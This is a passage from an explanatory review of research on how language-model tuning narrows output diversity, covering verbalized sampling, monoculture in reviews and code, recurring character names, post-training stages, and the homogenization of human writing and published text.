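The best possible model under RLHF is proportional to Ref(x) × e^(r(x)/β). Inserting the reward gives

M(x) ∝ Ref(x) × e^(quality(x)/β) × e^((α/β) × ln Ref(x))

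The last factor is the same as Ref(x) raised to the power α/β, so it can be combined with the first:

M(x) ∝ Ref(x)^(1 + α/β) × e^(quality(x)/β)

Where several responses are equally good, the quality factor is the same for all of them and drops out. What remains is the reference distribution raised to a power greater than 1, which sharpens it exactly as a low temperature does. Suppose the reference model gives the four remedies for income inequality in the same shares as the survey respondents. If α is four times β, the power is 5:

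| Answer | Reference model | After training with a power of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 99.2% |
| B | 20% | 0.6% |
| C | 15% | 0.15% |
| D | 10% | 0.02% |

This can happen even without a majority of raters favoring a higher minimum wage. Without the familiarity bonus, equal rewards would have left the reference model's shares unchanged.

To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more familiar response tended to score higher for helpfulness, with an estimated α of 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model used to measure familiarity. However, equally correct responses can differ in clarity, and clear writing is often more predictable, so part of this effect may reflect real differences in quality.

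The estimates also can't go straight into the formula, because they use the average log-probability per token and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole text. For a text of 100 tokens, the average is a hundredth of the total, so 0.57 would correspond to an α of 0.0057. With β at 0.1, the power would be about 1.06, far below 5. The ratings may also be on a different scale from the rewards used in training. The test therefore supports the claim that the bias exists, but doesn't show that it is strong enough to produce the collapse in the table.

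Zhang and colleagues' own results suggest that preference data can't be the main cause in every model. They measured how much poems by successive versions of Tulu-3, a 70-billion-parameter model, differed in meaning. Most of the loss in diversity came before the model had trained on any comparisons. The diversity score fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning, then to 10.8% after preference training with DPO.

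A rater who prefers familiar wording may still be happy with an unusual proposal written in a conventional style. The bias toward familiar wording would suppress B only to the extent that texts favoring B seem less familiar than texts favoring A.

### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called verbalized sampling, which requires no training. For example, instead of asking for a joke about coffee, the user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities. A model that always gives the most typical reply will answer the first request with the most typical joke, but it will answer the second with a varied set, because a varied set is the most typical reply to that request.

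In tests on poems, stories and jokes, verbalized sampling gave 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as asking for one response at a time. In the Tulu-3 experiment it kept about 67% of the base model's diversity after preference training, compared with 24% for the ordinary request. People also compared pairs of outputs from each method, on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Request | Jokes | Poems | Stories |
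|---|---|---|---|
| One response at a time | 1.83 | 1.90 | 2.74 |
| Five in a list | 2.93 | 2.07 | 2.76 |
| Five with probabilities | 3.01 | 2.39 | 3.06 |

For jokes, asking for a plain list brought nearly all the gain. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found that also asking for probabilities helped little on simple questions with many right answers. Within 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 93% of the possibilities when the prompt just asked for all of them and 87% when it also asked for probabilities. The smaller Llama 8B did very slightly better with probabilities.

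More varied answers are not necessarily in the right proportions. When Zhang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 list US states with probabilities, the result was close to how often each state appears in a large collection of training text. This is evidence that information from pre-training survives, but the shares in such a collection are not those of a population. The prompt can also request only responses below a certain probability. With a limit of 25%, a model that followed the instruction on the income question would leave out A, the majority's answer.

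Verbalized sampling may also help models reproduce the range of human behavior. When models played people whom someone was trying to persuade to donate to a charity, it brought the distribution of donations closer to that of real participants.

A simulation that needs a separate answer from each persona can't use a single list. For that case, Jang and colleagues shuffled the options and varied the wording between calls. This reduced the distance between the simulated answers and the public's from 0.46 to 0.36, while changing only spaces and punctuation had almost no effect. The differences between simulated Democrats and Republicans also came closer to the real ones, so the method did more than add noise.

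These methods show that some of the suppression happens when the model produces an answer, and that a different request can reverse part of it. They don't help someone who asks a chatbot once how to reduce income inequality and gets A. That person has no reason to suspect the model could also have produced B, and would probably get another version of A by asking again. A developer could have the software first ask the model for the percentages, pick an option at random in proportion to them, and then have the model write the answer. If the stated shares were correct, about 200 of every thousand users would get B.

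### How far to trust the stated percentages

The shares a model states can reflect stereotypes. In the book survey, 33% of Democrats' ratings were "very unlikely to read" and 12% were "very likely". When Meister and colleagues told models to answer as Democrats, the figures were 13% and 25%, which greatly overstated Democrats' interest in the books. Including the group's real answers to five similar questions in the prompt greatly reduced the error, but this requires survey data that a developer may not have.

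The percentages are also only about as accurate as people's guesses. On the two US datasets, GPT-4's stated distributions were at a distance of 0.20 from the real answers, compared with 0.25 for crowd workers who guessed at the same questions. Meister and colleagues do not find this encouraging, because people are known to misjudge their political opponents' views and nobody would replace a survey with such guesses.

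A model can get a high score just by spreading its percentages evenly over the options. Mongolia was the second-best match for OLMo-3.1-32B's stated percentages among the 66 countries and regions in the World Values Survey, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Liu and colleagues explain that Mongolians' answers are spread almost equally over the options, so a model that states nearly equal shares for lack of information will match them well.

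If models' stated percentages reflected real proportions, different models should give similar ones. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked nine open models how likely travelers with various traits were to fly to each of 300 US airports. Each model's top choices stabilized after a few repetitions. But Llama models of different sizes gave the same top five airports in fewer than 13% of cases, and changing the model's size altered the answers more than changing the traveler's description did. An exact match on five out of 300 airports is a strict test, and the researchers had no real travel data to check the answers against. Still, the models' percentages can't all be right, and even numbers that a model gives consistently may be made up.

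## Do free-form answers narrow in style and viewpoint too?

Most people who use a chatbot ask for advice, a story or a review, and get free text instead of a multiple-choice letter or a percentage. Minority responses are harder to measure in free text because two texts are rarely identical, so researchers have to decide which ones count as the same response. They also need to know what people would have written for the same request.

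### Book reviews and program code

In *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024) compared text written by models with text that people had already published. They collected ten Goodreads reviews for each of 742 books. Goodreads reviews were very likely part of the models' training data. They had several models write up to ten reviews of each book, and used a classifier to label every review as positive or negative.

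Their main measure is the share of books with over 95% positive reviews. For a book with ten reviews or fewer, this means every review was positive. The last column shows roughly how common negative reviews would be if all books were equally likely to get one.

| Source of the reviews | Books with only positive reviews | Implied share of negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Goodreads readers | 2.8% | 30% |
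| Llama-2, base model | 5.9% | 25% |
| Vicuna, Llama-2 after supervised fine-tuning | 44.7% | 8% |
| Llama-2-chat, Llama-2 after RLHF | 82.1% | 2% |

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote only positive reviews of every book. When prompted to write in the style of a particular person, they still wrote only positive reviews for over 97% of the books.

Wu and colleagues call this generative monoculture, meaning that a model's output for a task varies less than the human writing it could have learned the task from. The base model's reviews were close to the readers', so the narrowing probably came from tuning. The tuned models also praised some books that readers disliked, so they weren't just concentrating on the most common opinion of each book. Wu and colleagues suspect that raters' general preference for positive text carried over to reviews, where it doesn't belong.

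The paper concludes that RLHF reduces diversity the most, but Vicuna and Llama-2-chat are separate models with different tuning data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of RLHF. The classifier also had only two labels, so a review that criticized a book at length and then recommended it could count as positive. Some reviews labeled positive may therefore have contained negative opinions.

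In the same study, narrowing was mostly an advantage in programming. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet wrote solutions to 100 easy problems from a programming competition, and these were correct more than twice as often as people's solutions. The models' solutions also ran faster and used less memory. Among correct solutions, the models used fewer different algorithms than people did, and their solutions to the same problem were very similar, as measured by a plagiarism detector. A programmer who needs one working solution loses nothing from this lack of variety. But Wu and colleagues warn that if many companies use nearly the same code, they may share security flaws.

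### Fifty answers to the same request

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied a much wider range of requests. From a collection of real chatbot conversations, they extracted 26,070 requests that have many good answers, such as writing a motto or suggesting ideas. They had more than 70 models answer 100 of these requests 50 times each, and reported detailed results for 25 of the models.

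The researchers compared the answers using embeddings, which turn each text into a long list of numbers. Texts with similar content get similar lists, and the similarity of two lists is close to 1 when the texts are nearly the same. For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the model's 50 answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, so switching to another company's chatbot may add little variety. Two models from the Qwen family produced the same motto word for word: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

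These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two answers with different ideas would be. Jiang and colleagues report a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests, but note that this is not a matched baseline. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked for a better baseline, using pairs of answers that express different ideas. For example, one answer might compare time to a river and another to a thief, but both are short, about time and in the usual style of a chatbot. Such pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8.

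In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61% of answer pairs scored above 0.8 for similarity, two to three times the baseline share. Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same request, but the models also repeat ideas more than that alone would explain.

The two groups disagree about how the answers cluster. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, Jiang and colleagues saw two main clusters in a plot of the embeddings, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model read each answer and record what it compared time to, which could be several things. In answers from 43 of the models in the original study, 90.2% mentioned a river and 3.3% mentioned weaving. In answers from 15 newer models, the figures were 80.5% and 13.6%. This looks like one dominant mode with many small ones around it. Time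 was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

Neither study shows that the models give the rarer metaphors less often than people do. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, and if nine in ten people would also choose it, the models are imitating people accurately. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models.

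*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) does compare models with people, though on a simpler task. Readers had highlighted sentences in 120 web documents for their own purposes, and 18 models ranked the sentences in the same documents by importance. In a typical document of 70 sentences, where each reader or model picks 14, two readers share 4.1 picks, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 share 8.7.

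Part of this overlap arises because people and models both favor sentences in certain positions. After correction for position and length, the typical pair of models still agreed 2.3 times as much as two readers, although the smallest models agreed only about as much as people do. The study design also made the readers' selections noisier, because the researchers shortened long ones at random but kept each model's top choices. When they treated GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 the same way as readers, the gap between this pair and the readers halved. The study therefore supports the claim that models share preferences more than people do, but choosing sentences is a different task from writing them.

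Jiang and colleagues also tested whether reward models, which score answers, give similar scores to equally good answers. They collected 31,250 human ratings, with 25 people judging each answer or pair of answers. People often disagreed about which of two answers was better. The reward models' scores followed the average human rating less closely when the answers were similar in quality or the raters disagreed. Some of this drop is statistical, because a correlation falls when the answers differ little in quality. But if a reward model gives different scores to two answers that people like equally, preference training will favor one of them.

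### Elara, Elias and other recurring names

Language models that write fiction reuse a small set of character names, such as Elara and Elias. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) studied 20 models and 44,782 stories in four languages. Under ordinary conditions, two characters drawn at random from a model's stories had the same name 7.3% of the time on average, about as often as if the model had picked each name at random from a list of 14.

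Elara is a perfectly good name in any one story, so the repetition shows only across many of them.

When the most common names were banned, the models settled on other names and repeated those. The ban also cut the share of names found among real people by more than half. A better method had the model write the story with placeholders for the names and then propose several sets of names with probabilities, as in verbalized sampling. This alone reduced repetition by 89%. Keeping a count of the names already used, and favoring sets with less common ones, brought the chance of a match down to 0.4%. The count has to cover many stories because overuse can't be detected from a single request.

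Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one such habit, a recurring story about a character called Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in the data used to tune an open model. A developer could remove a habit like this by changing the tuning data, without changing the objective.

### Which stage of training removes the variety

*Narrowing the Horizon* (2026), a study of the topics models write about, notes that research has most consistently identified post-training (the tuning done after pre-training) as the main cause of the narrowing. Researchers disagree about which part of post-training matters most.

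Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* that models' answers varied much less after RLHF than after supervised fine-tuning alone. Repeated answers to the same request became more alike, and so did answers to different requests. But RLHF also helped the models handle kinds of input they had not seen in training.

Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models*, used a task from an earlier experiment in which people chose the color they most associated with a word such as "chalk" or "obligation" from 88 options. Each person chose twice, so the researchers could compare the variation in one person's choices with the differences between people.

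The researchers gave the task to ten open models, varying the prompt or temperature to simulate a population. None of the models produced as much variation between individuals as humans did. Preference-trained versions were usually at least as uniform as their untuned or fine-tuned counterparts, except for Gemma models when temperature was varied. Adding unrelated, shuffled text to the prompt increased diversity more than describing a persona did, which is further evidence that a demographic description is a poor substitute for an individual.

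Tuning also narrows the choice of words within a reply. The branching factor expresses this choice as a number of equally likely next words, so it is 12 if a model is choosing among 12 such words and close to 1 if the model is almost certain of the next one. Tuned models have a lower branching factor than base models, especially in the first few words. An opening such as "Sure" can make even a base model's continuation more predictable, so part of this effect may come from how replies begin.

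*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) has the most detailed comparison of stages. It follows the 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy from every stage. One version, Think, is trained to reason at length before answering, and another, Instruct, answers directly. Both go through supervised fine-tuning, preference training with DPO, and reinforcement learning, but with different data. The table shows how much of the base model's diversity in meaning each stage removed or restored, averaged over 15 tasks.

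| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62% | −38% |
| Preference training (DPO) | −4% | −23% |
| Reinforcement learning | +4% | −5% |
| Diversity remaining | 38% | 34% |

Fine-tuning removed the most variety in both versions, but preference training removed much more in Instruct than in Think. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the fine-tuning data. Think's examples came from only two other language models, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources. A mode-covering objective can't preserve variety that the examples lack, so Think had little left to lose by the time it reached preference training.

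The comparison in the table is imperfect because Instruct's training started from the fine-tuned copy of Think. Its fine-tuning therefore restored some diversity that earlier fine-tuning had removed. This shows that a model can recover variety from broader data, but not how much Instruct would have lost starting from the base model.

A third version, RL-Zero, skipped the first two stages and kept 93% of the base model's diversity, although its reinforcement learning had no KL penalty and so, in theory, should have left only the highest-scoring answer. But RL-Zero learned much less than the others. It solved between 50% and 61% of the GSM8K mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think, and a language model judge rated its stories no better than the base model's. It may have kept its diversity largely because training hardly changed how it writes.

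The narrowing mainly affected content. In story writing, Think's vocabulary became more varied, but its stories became much more alike in meaning, so readers might see the same plot in many different wordings. The judge still preferred Think's and Instruct's stories to the base model's over 97% of the time.

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that developers can't solve the problem only by changing how they use the model, because switching off Think's reasoning did not restore diversity. That result rules out only one remedy. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, verbalized sampling kept about two thirds of a base model's diversity. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that rewording a request for a metaphor, for example by asking for a startling image, made the most common idea less dominant, though it did not clearly increase the number of different ideas.

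### Several views in one reply

A loss of variety can also be an improvement. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that tuned models mostly leave out poor answers and combine the good ones in a single, longer reply. A base model asked how to reduce income inequality might recommend a higher minimum wage in one answer, recommend better access to education in another, and produce broken code in a third. A tuned model might discuss both proposals every time. Each user would then see more than one view, even though the answers would all be alike.

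The researchers tested this mainly with the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. On 50 open-ended questions, they compared each answer from Llama-2-chat with five from the base model. GPT-4 judged how helpful each base model answer was and how much of it the chat model's answer already covered. The base model answers with new content tended to be unhelpful, which suggests that tuning had not suppressed many useful ideas.

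Lake and colleagues used 434 disputed questions that allow a yes or no answer. Each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4 classified each answer as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". Most of the base model's answers took one side. The chat model gave "both" far more often, and usually took the same position in all five answers. Lake and colleagues describe this using Sorensen and colleagues' distinction between distributional pluralism, where different views appear across a model's answers, and Overton pluralism, where one answer presents a range of reasonable views. On these questions, tuning reduced distributional pluralism and increased Overton pluralism.

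This is a serious objection to treating every fall in diversity as a loss of minority views. Someone who wants to understand income inequality may learn more from a single reply that explains A, B, C and D than from a random draw that gives her only D. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* provides some support for the argument about quality. It counts diversity only among outputs good enough to use, and according to Karouzos and colleagues, models with preference training keep more diversity on this measure.

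Karouzos and colleagues tested the same idea on tasks with checkable requirements. They measured how much of the diversity loss remained when they counted only correct outputs. Removing errors explained over 90% of the loss on one set of programming problems and 62% on another, but only 36% to 43% on mathematics and about 17% on a test of following instructions. So in most of these tasks, the tuned models also produced a narrower range of correct answers. The method can't be applied directly to opinions, which have no list of correct answers.

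Lake and colleagues' first test has a related problem, because they used GPT-4 to identify the helpful answers. GPT-4 is itself a tuned model, so its ratings may be too low for views and styles that are rare among tuned models. The second test doesn't depend on helpfulness, but its "both" label is a poor measure of how well a reply presents each side. A reply with ten sentences on the majority's view and one on the minority's could get the same label as an even-handed one. And for some of the questions, such as whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, the two sides don't deserve equal treatment.

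The length of the replies explains only part of the similarity. On the disputed questions, the figures were:

| Model | Average length in words | Similarity between answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, base model | 37 | 0.17 |
| Llama-2-chat | 412 | 0.36 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 98 | 0.45 |

Similarity here is the share of distinct word stems that two answers have in common. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers were even more alike than Llama-2-chat's, though less than a quarter as long, so a model's answers can become uniform without being long surveys of opinion.

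The argument works less well for style. A reply can describe four policies, but it can't be both blunt and elaborately polite, or both 50 and 350 words long. A character in a story usually has one name. If every user gets the same tone, length or plot, none of the replies contain the alternatives.

It also fails when the model has to choose. A model can't answer "both" to a survey question that allows only one option, and Santurkar and colleagues found that text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single letter. The same happens when a user asks for one recommendation or a program needs a decision. A model that explains all four remedies for income inequality in an essay may still choose A every time someone asks for the best one.

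## Do people who use the same model come to write alike?

A chatbot's most common suggestion is often good, and a writer who takes it may produce a better text than she would have alone. But she can't see that many other writers got the same suggestion. Researchers call the resulting similarity between people's texts homogenization.

Suppose 100 writers each ask a model for a story idea and use the one they get. If the model is equally likely to give each of 20 good ideas, about five writers will use each idea, and two writers picked at random will have the same one 5% of the time. If the model instead gives one idea 81% of the time and each of the other 19 only 1% of the time, about 81 writers will use that idea, and two writers picked at random will have the same one 66% of the time.

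The effect also depends on how many people use the model. If only half of the 100 writers use it, and the rest all have different ideas of their own, the share of matching pairs falls from 66% to about 16%, because two writers can now match only if both used the model. This kind of similarity grows with the square of the share of users, so it can be barely noticeable while few people use a model and then rise quickly.

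### Experiments on writing with AI

In an early experiment, Padmakumar and He (2023) had people write argumentative essays alone, with a base model, or with InstructGPT, an OpenAI model tuned on human feedback. According to the summary in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (Inoshita, Omura and colleagues, 2026), writing with InstructGPT made different people's essays more similar and less varied in vocabulary and content.

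Doshi and Hauser (2024) found the same trade-off in short stories, where ideas from a model improved individual stories but made them more alike. Liu and Shu (2026) give the size of the effect in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*. Stories by writers who saw one AI idea had similarity scores 0.56 standard deviations higher than stories written without AI, a little over half the typical spread among unaided writers.

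Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) compared Indian and American writers and found that AI suggestions drew their writing toward Western styles. This convergence harms some writers more than others, because those who already write like the model lose little of their own style.

*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined at which stage of writing stories lose variety. Each story passed through a chain of planning, writing, and two rounds of review and revision, with a different person or AI agent at every step. Human judges rated the stories from all-AI chains as more creative than those from all-human chains, but the AI stories were less diverse.

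The researchers then put a human in one role in an otherwise AI-run chain. When a person did the planning, the stories were more diverse than the all-AI ones and just as creative. When a person did the revising, diversity also rose but creativity fell. Human writing or reviewing made much less difference. The AI agents tended to keep and elaborate on what a story already contained, which would explain why an unusual human plan survived the later steps. Each role had only 22 to 24 complete chains, so the ranking of the roles is less certain than the difference between all-human and all-AI stories.

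In most of those chains, AI did nearly all the work. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026) tested lighter help. Participants had about five minutes per essay to write one argumentative and one creative essay, and 247 of the 419 produced two usable essays. Some wrote alone. Others had one assistant, either GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6, which commented on the draft in at most 50 words at a time. The rest had both models at once in different roles. On the argumentative essay, for instance, one raised counterarguments while the other dealt with logic and evidence.

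A language model extracted three to five key points from each essay, and the researchers measured how similar these points were across people who had answered the same prompt. GPT-5.2 scored the essays' quality from 1 to 5, and on a sample of essays its scores agreed fairly well with those of human raters.

| Help with writing | Similarity of ideas | Gain in quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.735 | |
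| One assistant | 0.748 | +0.33 |
| Two assistants with different roles | 0.737 | +0.23 |

Having one assistant made people's ideas significantly more similar than writing alone, but having two did not. The evidence that ideas are less similar with two assistants than with one is weaker, because a gap that large would arise by chance 6.5% of the time if both had the same effect. The two models were also given different roles, so it is unclear whether any benefit came from the second model or from the roles. Writers with two assistants were the most likely to feel overwhelmed or confused.

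All these differences in similarity are small, perhaps because the assistants only commented on people's drafts. The experiment may also understate how alike users of a single model become, because the people with one assistant were split between two companies' models, so many of the pairs compared had used different models.

### How the request changes the result

Inoshita and colleagues tested whether the wording of a request matters. They had GPT-5-mini rewrite each of 1,375 student essays about car-free cities or the US Electoral College in response to three prompts. The first prompt was just to improve the essay. The second was to strengthen the argument, add counterarguments and make the paragraphs more coherent. The third was to rewrite the essay in the model's own way.

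GPT-5 then scored all the essays on five features of their structure. The table shows how much the variance of the scores, a measure of their spread, changed from the students' originals.

| Feature | "Improve" | Specific instructions | "In your own way" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical links between paragraphs | −78% | −68% | −69% |
| Originality of structure | −36% | −29% | −52% |
| Depth of argument | −47% | +89% | −52% |
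| Range of viewpoints | +30% | +4% | +46% |
| Movement between abstract and concrete | +36% | +41% | +31% |

The average quality score rose from 2.7 out of 6 to between 4.2 and 4.7. Inoshita and colleagues conclude that homogenization depends on how people use AI, because specific instructions reversed the effect on depth of argument.

The largest loss of variety in the table is in how well paragraphs connect, and it does little harm, since few students would want to keep disconnected paragraphs. Before the rewriting, the third of essays with the weakest links between paragraphs averaged 2.1 out of 5, and the third with the strongest averaged 3.5. After the simple request to improve, both groups averaged about 4.1. Some of this uniformity may come from the scoring, because GPT-5 may give nearly any fluent essay a 4.

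The gains in variety are doubtful too. Before the rewriting, the students' essays averaged only 2.1 out of 5 on depth of argument, which left little room for their scores to vary. A wider range of scores also doesn't mean a wider range of ideas. If the model added the same two counterarguments to every essay, the essays would become more alike in content, but the scores wouldn't reflect that. The students also took no part in the rewriting, so they couldn't reject changes as real users can.

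### Similarity that comes from length

Many studies of homogenization measure how similar texts are by comparing their embeddings. Liu and Shu show that this measure can change when only the length of the texts changes. They cut each of 20,000 Reddit comments to its first 10 words, then to longer openings of up to 150 words, so the writers and topics were the same at every length. With embeddings from DeBERTa, a model not designed to compare texts, the average similarity rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150. With BGE, which is trained to do so, it rose from 0.452 to 0.612. With a third model, mpnet, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 with no clear trend.

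The problem undermined an earlier study by Liu, which had found that conservatives' comments on a political forum became more alike after the release of ChatGPT. The average comment had shrunk from 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, then stayed about that length. Similarity fell as comments got shorter and leveled off when their length did. The statistical method projected the earlier fall into the following years, so similarity that had only leveled off counted as a rise. When Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, they still got 81% of the original effect.

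To find out which other results are at risk, they reviewed 31 studies that measure homogenization or diversity with embeddings. They rated 6 of the 12 studies that compare different periods as having at least a medium risk, but only 4 of the 19 that compare groups at one time. The ratings are their own judgment of the methods, and a study at risk may still be right. One of the studies at risk is an experiment on essay writing by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025), in which the groups' essays differed in length.

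Doshi and Hauser's result holds up better. Liu and Shu reanalyzed the stories with three embedding models. The AI-assisted stories were more alike under each model, but they were also 10% to 17% longer. With length controlled, the effect under DeBERTa was 0.21 standard deviations, just short of statistical significance.

A common correction for such embeddings can do more harm than the original problem. It subtracts the average embedding of all the texts and rescales what is left to a standard length. This correction reversed the result for Doshi and Hauser's stories, making the AI-assisted ones appear more diverse. The AI-assisted stories are closer to the average, so subtracting it leaves little of their embeddings, and the rescaling magnifies small differences between them.

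The objection hardly affects Kumar and colleagues' experiment, which compared short key points instead of whole essays. It would affect Li and colleagues' comparison if the AI stories were longer than the human ones. It doesn't apply to Inoshita and colleagues' scores, which don't use embeddings. Researchers should also be cautious when they use embeddings to compare base and tuned models, because tuned models often write much longer answers.

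### What has happened to published writing

Published text comes from ordinary writing rather than a five-minute task, but nobody assigned the writers to work with or without AI, so other changes over the same years can look like effects of AI.

Liu and Shu found that the measured similarity of answers jumped on two of Stack Exchange's large technical question-and-answer sites after ChatGPT appeared. The average answer had also grown, from 103 to 109 words on one site and from 95 to 110 on the other. Random answers of the same lengths produced an even larger jump in similarity, so there was no sign in the data that the content had converged.

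In *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) counted words and phrases in 14,262 papers from CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction, covering every meeting from 1982 to 2026. Authors submitted papers for the 2024 meeting in September 2023, so it was the first for which they could have widely used AI tools.

The researchers tested convergence most directly by measuring how often papers shared phrases. They drew 25 papers from each year, took the first 2,000 words of each, and calculated the share of four-word sequences that occurred in at least two papers. They repeated this with 60 random draws. The share was between 0.37% and 0.41% from 2009 to 2020, rose to between 0.42% and 0.45% in 2021–2025, and fell back to 0.39% in 2026. AI is an unlikely explanation for the increase, which was small, began three meetings before authors could have used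 the tools widely, and disappeared in the year when their use was probably most common.

Kosch and colleagues also report that vocabulary became more varied, with one measure rising by 19% from 2021–2023 to 2024–2026. They count this as evidence against homogenization, but the measure concerns variety within a paper. If every author began using the same hundred extra words, each paper's vocabulary would grow while the papers became more alike.

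Style did change in those years. Given one paper from before 2024 and one from after, a program that used only words such as "of", "this" and "while" would pick the later one 86% of the time, compared with 58% for a similar split at 2014. But a whole field can change its style while its authors stay as different from one another as before. The conference also grew from 637 papers in 2022 to 1,703 in 2026, which brought in many new authors, and the study did not follow individual authors over time.

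Some signs of AI use were temporary. "Delve" rose from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell to 0.06 in 2026. "Underscore" kept rising over the same years, from 0.12 to 0.83 to 1.23. Authors may have learned to delete words that readers associate with chatbots, or newer models may use them less.

Low use would also make convergence hard to detect. Liang and colleagues, cited by Kosch and colleagues, estimated that up to 22% of computer science papers showed signs of AI modification by late 2024. At that rate, both papers would be AI-modified in only about one in 20 pairs.

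### Traces of a writer's first language

*Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (Utami and Sasano, 2026) tested whether traces of authors' native languages are disappearing from research papers. The researchers trained classifiers to predict an author's native language from an English abstract. The test set had 50 abstracts on language technology from each of eight groups in each of three periods, so a random guess would be right 12.5% of the time. They also had GPT-4o rewrite the abstracts, with instructions ranging from light proofreading to a full revision.

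The table shows the share of abstracts that one classifier, based on Qwen3-14B, identified correctly. The last column comes from the rewriting experiment, and the others come from observations of published text.

| Native language | Up to 2015 | 2016–2022 | 2023–2025 | Up to 2015, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American English | 70% | 50% | 80% | 77% |
| British English | 56% | 32% | 28% | 11% |
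| French | 64% | 72% | 60% | 26% |
| Chinese | 92% | 88% | 86% | 53% |
| Japanese | 72% | 42% | 30% | 42% |
| Korean | 76% | 88% | 98% | 77% |
| Average of all eight | 73% | 64% | 63% | 48% |

Most of the decline seen in published abstracts came before chatbots. The difference between the last two periods was not statistically significant with either classifier. The researchers suggest that the earlier drop came from machine translation, which improved greatly around 2016, but topics and authors also changed.

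The classifier labeled about 106 of the 400 recent abstracts as Korean, although only 50 were, so the 98% for Korean does not mean that Korean authors became easier to recognize. The classifier was trained on abstracts from 1999 to 2021 and may have been misjudging a new style that all the groups share. The native-language labels are themselves estimates based on authors' names and institutions.

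The rewriting experiment is better evidence about AI because the abstracts were otherwise the same. The classifier's average score fell by 25 percentage points, and it correctly labeled only 11% of the British abstracts. Its score for American English rose slightly because it now labeled many other groups' abstracts as American. Utami and Sasano call this an upper bound on the effect of AI, because real authors don't all use the same model or have it rewrite everything.

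Some of these traces are mistakes that the writers would be glad to lose, such as a missing article in a Japanese researcher's abstract, which a proofreader would also correct. But AI rewriting removed British usage, which is not an error, more thoroughly than it removed any other group's traces.

### When models learn from AI-assisted writing

Writing produced with AI can end up in the training data of later models. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) found that when models train on the output of earlier models, generation after generation, the rarest responses disappear first.

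Rare answers can disappear by chance alone when one model trains on another's output. Suppose a new model trains on 100 answers from an old one. An answer that the old model gives 20% of the time is practically certain to be among them, but one it gives 1% of the time has a 37% chance of being absent. If the new model copies its training data exactly, it will never give the missing answer, and neither will any model trained on its output. If this process repeats with no new human data, only one answer eventually remains, and each answer's chance of being that one equals its original share.

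Real models train on far more text than this, so they lose rare answers more slowly, and new human writing can restore what has disappeared. Preference training and low temperatures speed up the loss by making rare answers rarer. New human writing helps less if the people writing it have come to write like the model.

Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, examine that last possibility with a mathematical model. It describes each writer's style, and the language model's, as a distribution over features such as word choices and sentence patterns. Whenever a writer uses the language model, her style moves part of the way toward a target:

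Target = (1 − λ) × her preferred style + λ × the model's style

The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures the pressure to conform, which may arise, for example, because reviewers reward standard phrasing. Suppose one writer prefers short sentences 80% of the time and another prefers them 20% of the time, while the language model uses them 50% of the time. With λ at 0.75, the writers end up using them 57.5% and 42.5% of the time. The gap between them shrinks from 60 points to 15, which is the original gap multiplied by 1 − λ. How quickly the writers adapt affects only how soon they reach these percentages.

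If everyone faces the same pressure, retraining the shared model on what its users write doesn't change this gap. It only shifts the shared style, which settles at the average of the writers' preferences.

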